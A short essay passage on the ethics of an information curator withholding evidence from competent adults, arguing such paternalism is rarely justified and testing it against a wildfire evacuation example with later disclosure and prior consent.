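Withholding isn't paternalistic when the reader has asked for it, or when the curator is protecting other people from a weapon. It is harder to justify when the curator hides evidence from competent adults for their own good and without their agreement. The curator would at least have to show that explaining had failed with similar people, that advice had failed too, and that the mistake it feared was grave and hard to undo.

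Those conditions are most likely to hold when somebody is about to make an important decision. But she usually has the strongest claim to the evidence then, because hiding it would cast doubt on her consent.

A defensible case of withholding would probably look more like an evacuation. Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town, and the eastern road is much safer than the other road out, even though three cars have crashed on it. In earlier drills, a quarter of drivers turned round when they heard about crashes like these, even after the curator had told them the other road was worse. The curator therefore tells everyone to take the eastern road and doesn't mention the crashes until they have arrived.

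The drivers do have a decision to make, but they have only minutes and can't study road statistics while driving. The curator hides one fact for an hour, then tells them what it hid and why. Its main aim is also to keep them alive, and the accuracy of their beliefs about the roads is a means to that. Even here, the town could have voted on the policy before the fire season, and anyone who wanted to hear about every crash could have said so.
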